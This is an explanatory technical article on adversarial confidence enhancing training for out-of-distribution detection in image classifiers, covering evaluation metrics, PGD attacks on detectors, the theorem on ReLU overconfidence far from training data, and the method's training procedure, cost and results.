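# Adversarial confidence enhancement training for out-of-distribution detection, and how it holds up when the adversary can do more than in training

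## Outliers, adversarial outliers and how a detector is scored

Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) trains an image classifier to give low confidence to pictures that belong to none of its classes, even after an adversary has altered them to raise the confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proposed it in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

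A classifier has a fixed list of classes and assigns every input to one of them. A network trained to recognize ten kinds of animals and vehicles will therefore give a photograph of a staircase one of those ten labels. The staircase is an *outlier*, or out-of-distribution input, which means it belongs to none of the classes in the training data. An *in-distribution* (or normal) input is the kind the classifier learned to label. Out-of-distribution detection means telling the two apart, so that a system can refuse the outlier or hand it to a person instead of acting on a meaningless label.

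Most experiments use a few standard image collections. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs in a hundred classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. Researchers train a network on one collection and take outliers from the others.

### From logits to a detector

For an input $x$, the last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

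$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)} + e^{f_2(x)} + \dots + e^{f_K(x)}}$$

The *confidence* is the largest of these class probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is about 0.67. Raising the first logit from 2 to 4 increases the confidence to about 0.94. The confidence cannot fall below $1/K$, its value when all logits are equal.

The simplest detector accepts an input if its confidence reaches some threshold and rejects it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that this works surprisingly well, because outliers tend to get lower confidence than normal inputs. But an outlier's confidence can still be high. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits usually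 scored higher still, so the confidence could separate most digits from most noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high confidence on noise to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes of probability. A confidence value alone is therefore weak evidence of whether an input is normal, and developers have to set the threshold from data, usually from the confidences of normal inputs held out of training.

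### AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher confidence than a random outlier. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, outliers usually get higher confidence than in-distribution inputs. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the threshold varies, so computing AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

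For example, a detector might assign confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to four normal inputs, and 0.85, 0.5 and 0.4 to three outliers. A pair of one normal input and one outlier is correctly ordered if the normal input has the higher confidence. This is true of one pair containing the 0.85 outlier and all eight pairs containing the other two, so nine of the twelve pairs are correctly ordered and the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. If an adversary alters the second outlier so that its confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.95, none of its four pairs is correctly ordered. The AUROC then drops to 5/12, about 0.42, which is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

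FPR at 95% TPR measures a detector at a single threshold, set so that 95% of normal inputs pass. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of normal inputs the detector accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of outliers it accepts. With only four normal inputs, all four have to pass, which puts the threshold at 0.6. At that threshold, one outlier in three passes before the attack and two in three pass after it. Some papers treat outliers as the positive class and call the same quantity a false negative rate, so comparing figures across papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

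Both measures depend on the set of outliers as well as the detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested one digit classifier on two sets of outliers, and its AUROC was 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets and 85% against printed letters.

### How an adversary alters an input

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an input, usually a small one, that an adversary picks in order to change the model's output. Any statement about robustness to such changes needs a *threat model*, which lays down the changes the adversary may make, the inputs they apply to, and what the adversary knows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formalised the first part as a set of allowed perturbations around each input. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε,

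$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon\},$$

that is, all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. Image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, hence the common radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, which some papers write simply as ε = 8. A change of that size is hard to see, but the adversary may make it to every value at once, and a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. Thousands of tiny pushes on the same logit add up. An ℓ2 ball instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so the adversary can spend the whole allowance on a few pixels. A *generalised* threat model allows more than the ball used in training.

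Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search the ball. The attack starts at the original image or at a random point near it. It computes the gradient of some target quantity $s$ with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that increases $s$, and pulls the result back into the ball if it has left:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x s(x^{t})\right)$$

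For an ℓ∞ ball, the projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can reach 0.53 in three steps. A fourth step in the same direction would take it to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53. In an attack on a classifier, $s$ is the classification loss for the true label. An outlier has no true label, and the target is the detector, so the attacker follows the gradient of the detector's score instead (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, *Out-of-Distribution Data*, 2024).

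PGD can miss the worst point in the ball. To see how often that matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence concerns classifiers, however, and a strong attack may need thousands of iterations to measure robustness accurately, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). An AUROC measured under PGD is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC.

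Attacks also differ in how much the adversary knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a *white-box* attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. PGD as described is a white-box attack because it needs the network's gradients, though a black-box attacker can estimate them by changing an input slightly and observing how the output changes. Few real adversaries have white-box access, but evaluators assume it to test the system against the worst case.

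### Two directions of attack

An *adversarial outlier* is an outlier whose confidence an adversary has raised until the detector accepts it. An adversary can also lower the confidence of a normal input until the detector rejects it, which causes a false alarm. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) criticize earlier detectors for treating every attacked normal input as an outlier. A system that rejects legitimate inputs whenever someone adds faint noise to them is not very useful, though one could argue that a tampered picture deserves rejection whatever it shows.

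The plain confidence detector resists neither attack. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) ran 40 steps of PGD against it on CIFAR-10 networks and averaged the results over six outlier collections. At a radius of 2/255, the AUROC was 58% when the attack raised confidence on outliers and 68% when it lowered confidence on normal inputs. At 8/255, it fell to 3.8% and 27.9%. An AUROC of 3.8% means an attacked outlier receives higher confidence than an unmodified normal image about 96% of the time.

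Defending a detector against attacks in one direction can weaken it against attacks in the other. Stoica and colleagues tested PRO, an add-on that perturbs each input to reduce its score before the detector judges it, on CIFAR-100 at 4/255. Added to the fDBD detector, PRO increased AUROC from 32.9% to 38.8% under the score-lowering attack but reduced it from 30.4% to 28.4% under the score-raising attack. A claim that a detector is "robust" should therefore state the direction of attack. ACET trains only against attacks that raise the scores of outliers.

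### The first systematic attacks with outliers

Until 2019, research on adversarial examples dealt almost entirely with altered normal inputs, while research on outlier detection dealt with unaltered outliers. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) studied altered outliers. They tested eleven networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, using PGD to perturb images from outside each network's training distribution towards target classes, mostly chosen at random. This attack also works against a detector that thresholds confidence, because a confident prediction of any class passes the threshold.

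They tried it on two detectors for CIFAR-10. ODIN rescales the logits and nudges each input towards higher confidence before scoring it, which helps to separate unaltered outliers. The other was a confidence-calibrated classifier, a network that had learned to give nearly uniform probabilities on synthetic outliers. Both had thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images. Without an attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of the outliers in every collection, and the calibrated classifier caught 83.5% of those from ImageNet. With the attack, the share of outliers accepted (FPR at 95% TPR, in per cent) was as follows:

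| Source of the outliers | ODIN, ε = 8/255 | Calibrated, ε = 8/255 | ODIN, ε = 16/255 | Calibrated, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 46.4 | 97.4 | 47.5 |
| VOC12 (photographs of objects) | 74.4 | 47.1 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 42.5 | 98.7 | 45.4 |
| MNIST | 72.6 | 4.6 | 99.8 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 20.9 | 4.2 | 21.9 |

ODIN's low figures for noise are specific to the network tested; with a different architecture, nearly all the altered noise images got past the detector. The calibrated classifier's apparent robustness is suspicious because its figures barely change when the radius doubles, and Sehwag and colleagues could not get close to 100% even with no limit on the changes. An adversary with no limit could replace the outlier with a real photograph of a truck, which the detector would accept about 95% of the time. The attack was probably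 failing to find images that the detector would accept, and Sehwag and colleagues themselves suspected uninformative gradients.

They then tested *adversarially trained* classifiers, the strongest defence then available. These networks are trained on the worst point PGD can find around each training image, with the correct label. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the attack reached its chosen class every time. Adversarial training at 8/255 cut its success rate to 22.9% when it started from CIFAR-10 images. The attack still succeeded 44.9% of the time from ImageNet images and 87.9% from Gaussian noise, neither of which the training had covered.

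These rates measure how often attacks reached a randomly chosen class when no detector was used, so they can't be converted directly into an FPR. Successful attacks from ImageNet images had an average confidence of 0.78, compared with 0.93 for ordinary test images on the same network, and a strict threshold would have stopped some of them. But an adversary who only wants to be accepted can target whichever class is easiest. The choice of class greatly affects the success rate, which fell to 7.1% for attacks from noise when the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability.

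The attack also worked without access to the network. Sehwag and colleagues tested it on a commercial content-moderation service run by Clarifai, starting from 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise that the service had rated "safe". After about 3,000 queries on average, the service rated every image as explicit, gory, suggestive or drug-related, with a mean confidence of 0.7.

They proposed adding outliers to the adversarial training, with an extra "background" class to which the network learned to assign attacked outliers. Five thousand ImageNet images were enough to cut the success rate of attacks using ImageNet outliers from 44.9% to 7.4%, and accuracy on normal images fell by at most one percentage point when the training outliers came from a single collection. Some of the benefit carried over to other outliers. Training on VOC12 images lowered the success rate of ImageNet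 attacks to 15.8%, but training on MNIST digits only lowered it to 42.9%. The gains also shrank when attacks exceeded the training radius. For the network trained with ImageNet outliers, doubling the attack radius to 16/255 raised the success rate of ImageNet attacks from 7.4% to 39.1%.

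## Why ordinary networks are confident far from their training data

Multiplying every pixel of almost any image by a large enough number makes most networks of a very common type nearly certain of some class. Hein and colleagues proved this in a few steps in the paper that introduced ACET. PGD has to search for a change that makes a network accept an outlier, but no search is necessary this far from the training data.

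### ReLU networks are affine in pieces

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of offsets. Every layer except the last, which produces the logits, then applies a nonlinear function to each result. In a ReLU network that function is $\sigma(t) = \max\{0, t\}$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

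Each hidden unit (one entry in the output of an intermediate layer) is therefore either on, passing its value along, or off, contributing zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a chain of multiplications and additions, which collapses into a single affine map:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

The matrix $V$ has one row for each class and one column for each input value, and $a$ is a vector of constants. A different pattern gives a different $V$ and $a$.

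A first-layer unit switches on where a weighted sum of the inputs crosses a threshold, so it is on in one half of the input space and off in the other. While the patterns in earlier layers stay fixed, the values in each later layer are also affine in $x$, so the same reasoning applies. The inputs that share a pattern therefore form an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. This region is a convex polytope, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so finitely many polytopes cover the whole input space, and some of them must extend to infinity.

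This description also covers more complex networks, because convolutions, residual connections and average pooling are linear, and max pooling and leaky ReLU are piecewise affine.

### From a ray to certainty

Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it along a ray from the origin. The ray can't leave a polytope and come back, because polytopes are convex and the polytope would have to contain the whole segment between the two visits. There are finitely many polytopes, so the ray changes polytope only finitely often and stays in one beyond some $\alpha$. This is Lemma 3.1 of Hein and colleagues.

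Their Theorem 3.1 has one condition, that the matrix $V$ of each region has no two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ with

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1,$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$. In other words, some finite $\alpha$ achieves any confidence short of 1. The proof runs as follows.

1. By the lemma, the ray ends in a region with a fixed $V$ and $a$. There the logit of class $l$ is $\alpha \langle v_l, x\rangle + a_l$, where $v_l$ is the row of $V$ for that class and $\langle v_l, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of its entries with those of $x$.
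2. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_l, x\rangle$. A tie between two classes requires $\langle v_k - v_l, x\rangle = 0$. Since the rows differ, this holds only on a flat slice of the input space with zero volume, hence the "almost every" in the theorem.
3. For any other class $l$, the difference $f_l(\alpha x) - f_k(\alpha x)$ equals $\alpha \langle v_l - v_k, x\rangle + a_l - a_k$. The factor multiplying $\alpha$ is negative, so the difference falls without limit, whatever the constants are.
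4. The confidence in class $k$ is $1 / (1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{f_l - f_k})$. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, and the confidence approaches 1.

A very small network shows the effect. Let the input be a single number $x$, with two hidden units $h_1 = \max\{0, x - 1\}$ and $h_2 = \max\{0, 3 - x\}$, and let the two logits be $f_1 = h_1$ and $f_2 = h_2$. The network has three regions: below 1, between 1 and 3, and above 3. At $x = 2$ both logits equal 1 and the confidence is 0.5, as low as it can be with two classes. Scaling this input by $\alpha$ gives:

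| $\alpha$ | Input $\alpha x$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.9999 |

Once the input passes 3, it stays in the last region, and the gap between the logits grows by 2 with each unit of $\alpha$. The training data doesn't have to support that growth, because the network extends the slope it has at the edge.

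Identical rows would keep the difference between two logits constant throughout a region. Hein and colleagues find this hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. It can happen, for instance, where every unit in the last hidden layer is off, which makes $V$ zero, but the theorem then fails only for rays that eventually stay in that region.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that scaling a single input value has the same effect as scaling the whole input if $V$ has no zero entries and the column for that value has no repeated entries. The paper was motivated by medical records, where one measurement can be far outside the range seen in training while the others look ordinary. It also considers ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, and scores other than confidence, such as the entropy of the class probabilities. As the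 value grows, these scores settle at a fixed level and no longer reflect how far the input has moved. That level may still indicate uncertainty, because the networks may disagree.

### Why rescaling and rejection do not help

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax, with $T$ usually chosen on held-out normal data. A large $T$ lowers the confidence of any given input, but the logit gap still grows in proportion to $\alpha$. In the example above, with $T = 1000$, the confidence is about 0.502 at $\alpha = 5$ but above 0.9999 at $\alpha = 5000$. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. ODIN also moves each input a step towards higher confidence, which doesn't help with these inputs.

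In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) measured confidence on uniform random noise multiplied by 2,000. A CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence was 98.7% on the noise and 97.1% on real test images. Temperature scaling lowered these figures to 98.4% and 95.4%. The AUROC was about 10% with or without temperature scaling.

A reject option based on a confidence threshold fails for the same reason, since a confidence close to 1 passes any threshold a developer would set. Adding a "none of these" class is not guaranteed to help either, because its logit is one more affine function. In the outermost regions, the class whose logit grows fastest gets the highest confidence, and that may not be the extra class.

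Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, tested several such methods on noise scaled by 10,000 and on noise moved 10,000 units in a random direction. Standard networks for five image collections accepted at least 99.4% of these inputs at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to give equal class probabilities on a large set of outlier images, did no better on CIFAR-10, where it accepted all of the noise. The network with an extra class accepted an average of 20% of the scaled noise over five runs, with an error bar of 20 points. Four runs that rejected everything and one that accepted everything would produce these figures, so whether the extra class scores highest far from the training data seems to depend on chance.

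Rashid and colleagues computed the extra logit from the squares of the network's last hidden values, with positive weights, so that it outgrows the ordinary logits far from the training data without depending on chance. Their network accepted none of the far-away inputs.

### A classifier that becomes unsure with distance

High confidence far from the data is not a property of classifiers in general. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

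$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{n} c_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Each term is a bump around one training point, with a width set by $\gamma$ and a height set by the learned weight $c_{kl}$. Far from all training points, every term is close to zero, so all logits are close to zero and the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$.

Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues says how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training point, and let $C$ be the largest value of $\sum_l |c_{jl} - c_{kl}|$ over all pairs of classes $j$ and $k$. If

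$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{C}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right),$$

then every class probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$. The proof uses the fact that no two logits can differ by more than $C e^{-\gamma r^2}$. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep the confidence at or below 0.11. Because of the logarithm, even a hundred times larger $C$ only raises that distance to 3.40.

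Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) provides one by adding two density models to a ReLU network, one for normal inputs and one for outliers. The final probabilities are a weighted average of the network's probabilities and a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes. Far from the data, the outlier model outweighs the normal one, so the probability of each class approaches $1/K$.

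### Networks and inputs outside the theorem

The theorem applies only if the logits can grow without limit. Layer normalization rescales the values in a layer to a standard size for each input separately. Rashid and colleagues point out that this keeps everything after such a layer bounded, including the logits. Batch normalization doesn't keep them bounded, because it takes its scale from the training data.

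Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. A single layer normalization anywhere in the network bounds the expected output for every training set, however far the input is from the training data, whereas without one some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. Bounded logits can still be far enough apart to give high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 7 between the logits gives a confidence of 99.9%. Layer normalization therefore prevents confidence from approaching 1 as inputs move farther away, but it doesn't ensure that the network is unsure about outliers.

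Many newer networks also replace ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU, and the proof doesn't automatically carry over to them. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one measurement, a GELU network diverged on both sides of its training range, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

For less artificial inputs, there is evidence that networks become less confident far from their training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became more unusual, predictions tended to drift towards the best constant answer, the one a model would give without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that means equal probabilities. Unusual inputs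 produced smaller values in the later layers, so the fixed offsets determined the output.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers inputs scaled up by a large factor, such as a photograph multiplied by 2,000. A sketch differs from a photograph in other ways. Inputs can be "far from the training data" in quite different ways, and distance along a ray is a poor model for many of them. Most of the test inputs still belonged to the known classes, so the result is weaker evidence about outliers in the strict sense, which belong to none of those classes. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

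### What the theorem means for images

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so valid images lie in a bounded box, which the ray leaves at a finite $\alpha$. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. It shows that nothing in a ReLU network gives it low confidence by default and that adjusting the softmax afterwards can't fix this. This is a reason to train for low confidence inside the box, as ACET does on noise images and the points around them, but it doesn't prove that an ordinary network fails on any valid image.

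They then measured how much scaling this takes in practice. Starting from uniform random noise, they searched for the smallest $\alpha \ge 1$ at which a network reached 99.9% confidence, and took the median over 10,000 trials. In a second test, they projected the scaled noise back into the box and counted how often the confidence was still above 95%. In the table, SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs, and "plain" means ordinary training.

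| Training data | Median α, plain | Median α, ACET | Overconfident in the box, plain | Overconfident in the box, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The median $\alpha$ is finite on all four collections, as the theorem predicts, and ACET raises it on three of them. The results inside the box matter more for an image detector, and the median $\alpha$ predicts them poorly. On CIFAR-100, ACET left the median at 9.9, but no valid image still got high confidence. On SVHN, ACET nearly doubled the median, but half of the valid images still got high confidence.

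The plain networks' results show that they are overconfident even on valid images, though rather odd ones. Clipping noise scaled by 8.1 sets about 88% of the pixel values to 1, and clipping noise scaled by 45.3 sets about 98% to 1, so these images are mostly white. If each network was tested at its own values of $\alpha$, the plain and ACET networks were tested on different images, so the drop from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 is not a strictly like-for-like comparison.

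ACET's effect is erratic outside the box. When Kristiadi and colleagues tested ACET networks on noise scaled by 2,000, mean confidence was 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on CIFAR-100, but only 17.9% on SVHN. This nearly reverses the earlier results, where the MNIST network withstood enormous scaling and the typical SVHN input needed a factor of only about 50. Low confidence far outside the box therefore seems to depend on the particular network and the details of its training rather than on anything the ACET objective guarantees.

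## Training for low confidence around outliers, step by step

The usual training loss makes the network confident and correct on normal images. ACET adds a term that keeps it unsure on outliers and on every image close to them. Hein and colleagues call the method both "adversarial confidence enhancing training" and "adversarial confidence enhanced training". They start from a simpler version without attacks on the outliers.

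### The loss on unaltered outliers

The simpler version is confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{CE}(Y, f(X))\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[L_{out}(f, Z)\right],$$

where $X$ is a random training image, $Y$ is its label, and $f$ stands for the network's logits. $Z$ is a random outlier from a source that the developer chooses, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random draws, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the outlier term. The two losses are

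$$L_{CE}(y, f(x)) = -\log p_y(x), \qquad L_{out}(f, z) = \max_{k} \log p_k(z).$$

$L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary training. It is zero when the correct class has probability 1 and grows as that probability falls. $L_{out}$ is the logarithm of the confidence, so it is zero at full confidence and negative below that.

The outlier loss is lowest when all classes are equally probable. The largest of the $K$ probabilities can't be below their average, $1/K$, and equals it only if all the probabilities are equal, so the minimum of $L_{out}$ is $-\log K$. With ten classes, the minimum is about −2.30, at a confidence of 0.1.

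Meinke and Hein interpret $\lambda$ as the expected number of outliers per normal input, so $\lambda = 1$ means expecting as many outliers as normal inputs. They assume that normal inputs and outliers arrive mixed together, and that each outlier's label is picked uniformly at random. Choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable then leads to an objective of nearly this form. In principle, they write, the choice of $\lambda$ should also reflect how harmful an overconfident answer would be.

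CEDA only makes sense if the outlier source almost never produces an in-distribution image. Otherwise, one loss term trains the model to be confident on the same input for which the other trains it to have low confidence.

### Why low confidence at the outlier is not enough

A linear classifier with two classes shows what CEDA leaves open. Let the input be a CIFAR-10-sized image with 3,072 values, and let $g(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$ be the difference between the two logits. The probability of the first class is then $1/(1 + e^{-g(x)})$. An outlier $z$ with $g(z) = 0$ has a confidence of 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes, so CEDA cannot lower it further.

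An adversary can now change each input value by $\varepsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change raises $g$, and together they raise it by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If every weight has size 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the increase is

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 3072 \approx 3.07,$$

and the confidence goes from 0.5 to about 0.956. No pixel value has moved by more than three of the 255 steps in an image file. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced adversarial examples to this effect. The limit on each single change stays the same as the number of inputs grows, while the combined effect grows in proportion to it.

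Training on many random points around each outlier would hardly help. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 0.01, most of the changes cancel. The change in $g$ has a standard deviation of only $0.01 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.055$, so a typical neighbour has a confidence of about 0.51. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same inefficiency when they trained digit classifiers on normal images with random noise added. Those networks got 86% or 90% of adversarial images wrong, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial images cut the error to 18%.

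The method needs a more flexible network than this linear model, in which the only way to lower the worst confidence around an outlier with $g(z) = 0$ is to shrink the weights. Keeping that confidence at or below 0.6 throughout the ball would require an average weight size of about 0.013, almost eight times smaller than before, and would make the classifier that much less responsive to normal images too. A ReLU network has a different affine map in each region of the input space, so its output can be nearly flat around the outliers and steep where the normal images lie.

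### Training on the worst point in the ball

ACET replaces each outlier with the most confident image in the ball around it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{CE}(Y, f(X))\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{u \in B_\varepsilon(Z)} L_{out}(f, u)\right]$$

The variable $u$ runs over all images that the adversary could make from $Z$. If the maximum is low, the classifier has low confidence on all of them. Mądry and colleagues had used the same nesting of a maximum inside a minimization to train robust classifiers, but their adversary altered the normal images, which ACET leaves unchanged.

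Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a realistic network, so training approximates it with PGD. The training step below uses the attack details from *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020).

1. Draw $B$ labelled training images and $\lambda B$ outliers, rounding up.
2. For each outlier $z$, run PGD on $L_{out}(f, u)$ for a fixed number of steps, starting at $u = z$ and clipping the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 as well as to the ball.
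3. Keep $u^*$, the most confident image found along the way.
4. Add $L_{CE}$ over the training images to $L_{out}$ over the images $u^*$, and divide the sum by $B$.
5. Compute the gradient of the result with respect to the network's weights, holding each $u^*$ fixed, and take a small step against it.

The next training step needs a new attack because the weights have changed and the old $u^*$ may no longer be the worst point. A developer who prefers to draw equal numbers of images and outliers can multiply the outlier loss by $\lambda$ instead of using $\lambda$ to set the ratio of outliers to images. Doing both would apply $\lambda$ twice.

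Step 5 holds $u^*$ fixed even though this worst point depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this under smoothness conditions. If a single point attains the maximum, then for a tiny change of the weights the maximum changes at the same rate as the loss at that point. The argument holds only approximately here, because PGD may miss the true maximum and ReLU networks have kinks.

### The 2019 settings

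Hein and colleagues used noise images as training outliers. They made half of them by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing every pixel uniformly at random. They then blurred the images to give the noise some larger-scale structure and stretched the contrast back to the full range.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Radius $\varepsilon$ of the ℓ∞ ball | 0.3 |
| Attack steps in training | 40 |
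| Step size $\alpha$ | 0.0075 |
| Weight $\lambda$ | 1 (half of each batch is noise) |
| Length of training | 100 epochs (passes through the training data) |

A radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the common 8/255. A ball that large around a photograph could contain images that a person would assign to one of the classes, but a ball around noise is extremely unlikely to contain any. The attacked noise images in the paper still look like noise.

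The attack's 40 steps of 0.0075 add up to exactly 0.3, the radius of the ball, so a pixel reaches the edge only if it moves in the same direction every time. Bitterwolf and colleagues also used 40 steps, but each was $2\varepsilon/41$ long, so a pixel can cross nearly the whole width of the ball and recover from a wrong start.

### What the training costs

Most of the computation goes into the attack, because each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update on the same image. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate that adversarial training with $T$ attack steps takes roughly $T + 1$ times as much computation as ordinary training.

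Counted the same way, ACET with 40 steps and $\lambda = 1$ takes 42 passes per training image: one for the image itself, 40 for the attack on the outlier that accompanies it, and one for the weight update on that outlier. Ordinary training takes one pass, and CEDA takes two. Hein and colleagues likewise say that ACET's complexity is similar to that of standard adversarial training. A network that normally trains in an hour would take nearly two days. Using the trained network requires no extra computation.

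Actual training times may be slightly shorter than the rule predicts. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues measured 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for training with seven attack steps, which is 6.9 times as long rather than 8. They also cut the adversarial training time to 785 minutes, with about the same robustness, by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. Their experiments covered attacks on normal images, but the method doesn't depend on labels and might also speed up ACET.

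### When training fails

ACET can also fail to train. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) call it difficult to train in general. They couldn't get a robust detector for CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, a fairly deep standard network, because the attack seemed to stop working during training. They switched to the smaller ResNet18, but that also failed on CIFAR-100. Once the attack stops finding images that raise the network's confidence, ACET is effectively CEDA with 21 times the compute, and the training loss is misleadingly low. A developer should therefore check the network with a separate, stronger attack during training.

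Another risk is that the network learns to be unsure about every input. With $\lambda = 1$, a network that always gives every class equal probability has a total loss of $\log K - \log K = 0$, the same as a network that is perfect on normal images but fully confident on every attacked outlier. The ideal network has a loss of $-\log K$, but early in training, when the attack always succeeds, being unsure about everything is an easy way to reduce the outlier term. Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced the terms gradually. For ACET, they trained for two epochs on normal images alone and four with unattacked outliers before they switched on the attack.

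### What the 2019 experiments found

Hein and colleagues trained three networks on each of four image collections, one with ordinary training ("plain"), one with CEDA and one with ACET. All three used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that by itself reduces overconfidence, so the plain network was a fairly strong baseline. They tested the networks on other image collections, on new noise images and on attacked noise. The test attack used the training radius of 0.3 but took 200 steps instead of 40.

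These are the AUROC values for the networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Inputs to separate from CIFAR-10 | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attacked noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
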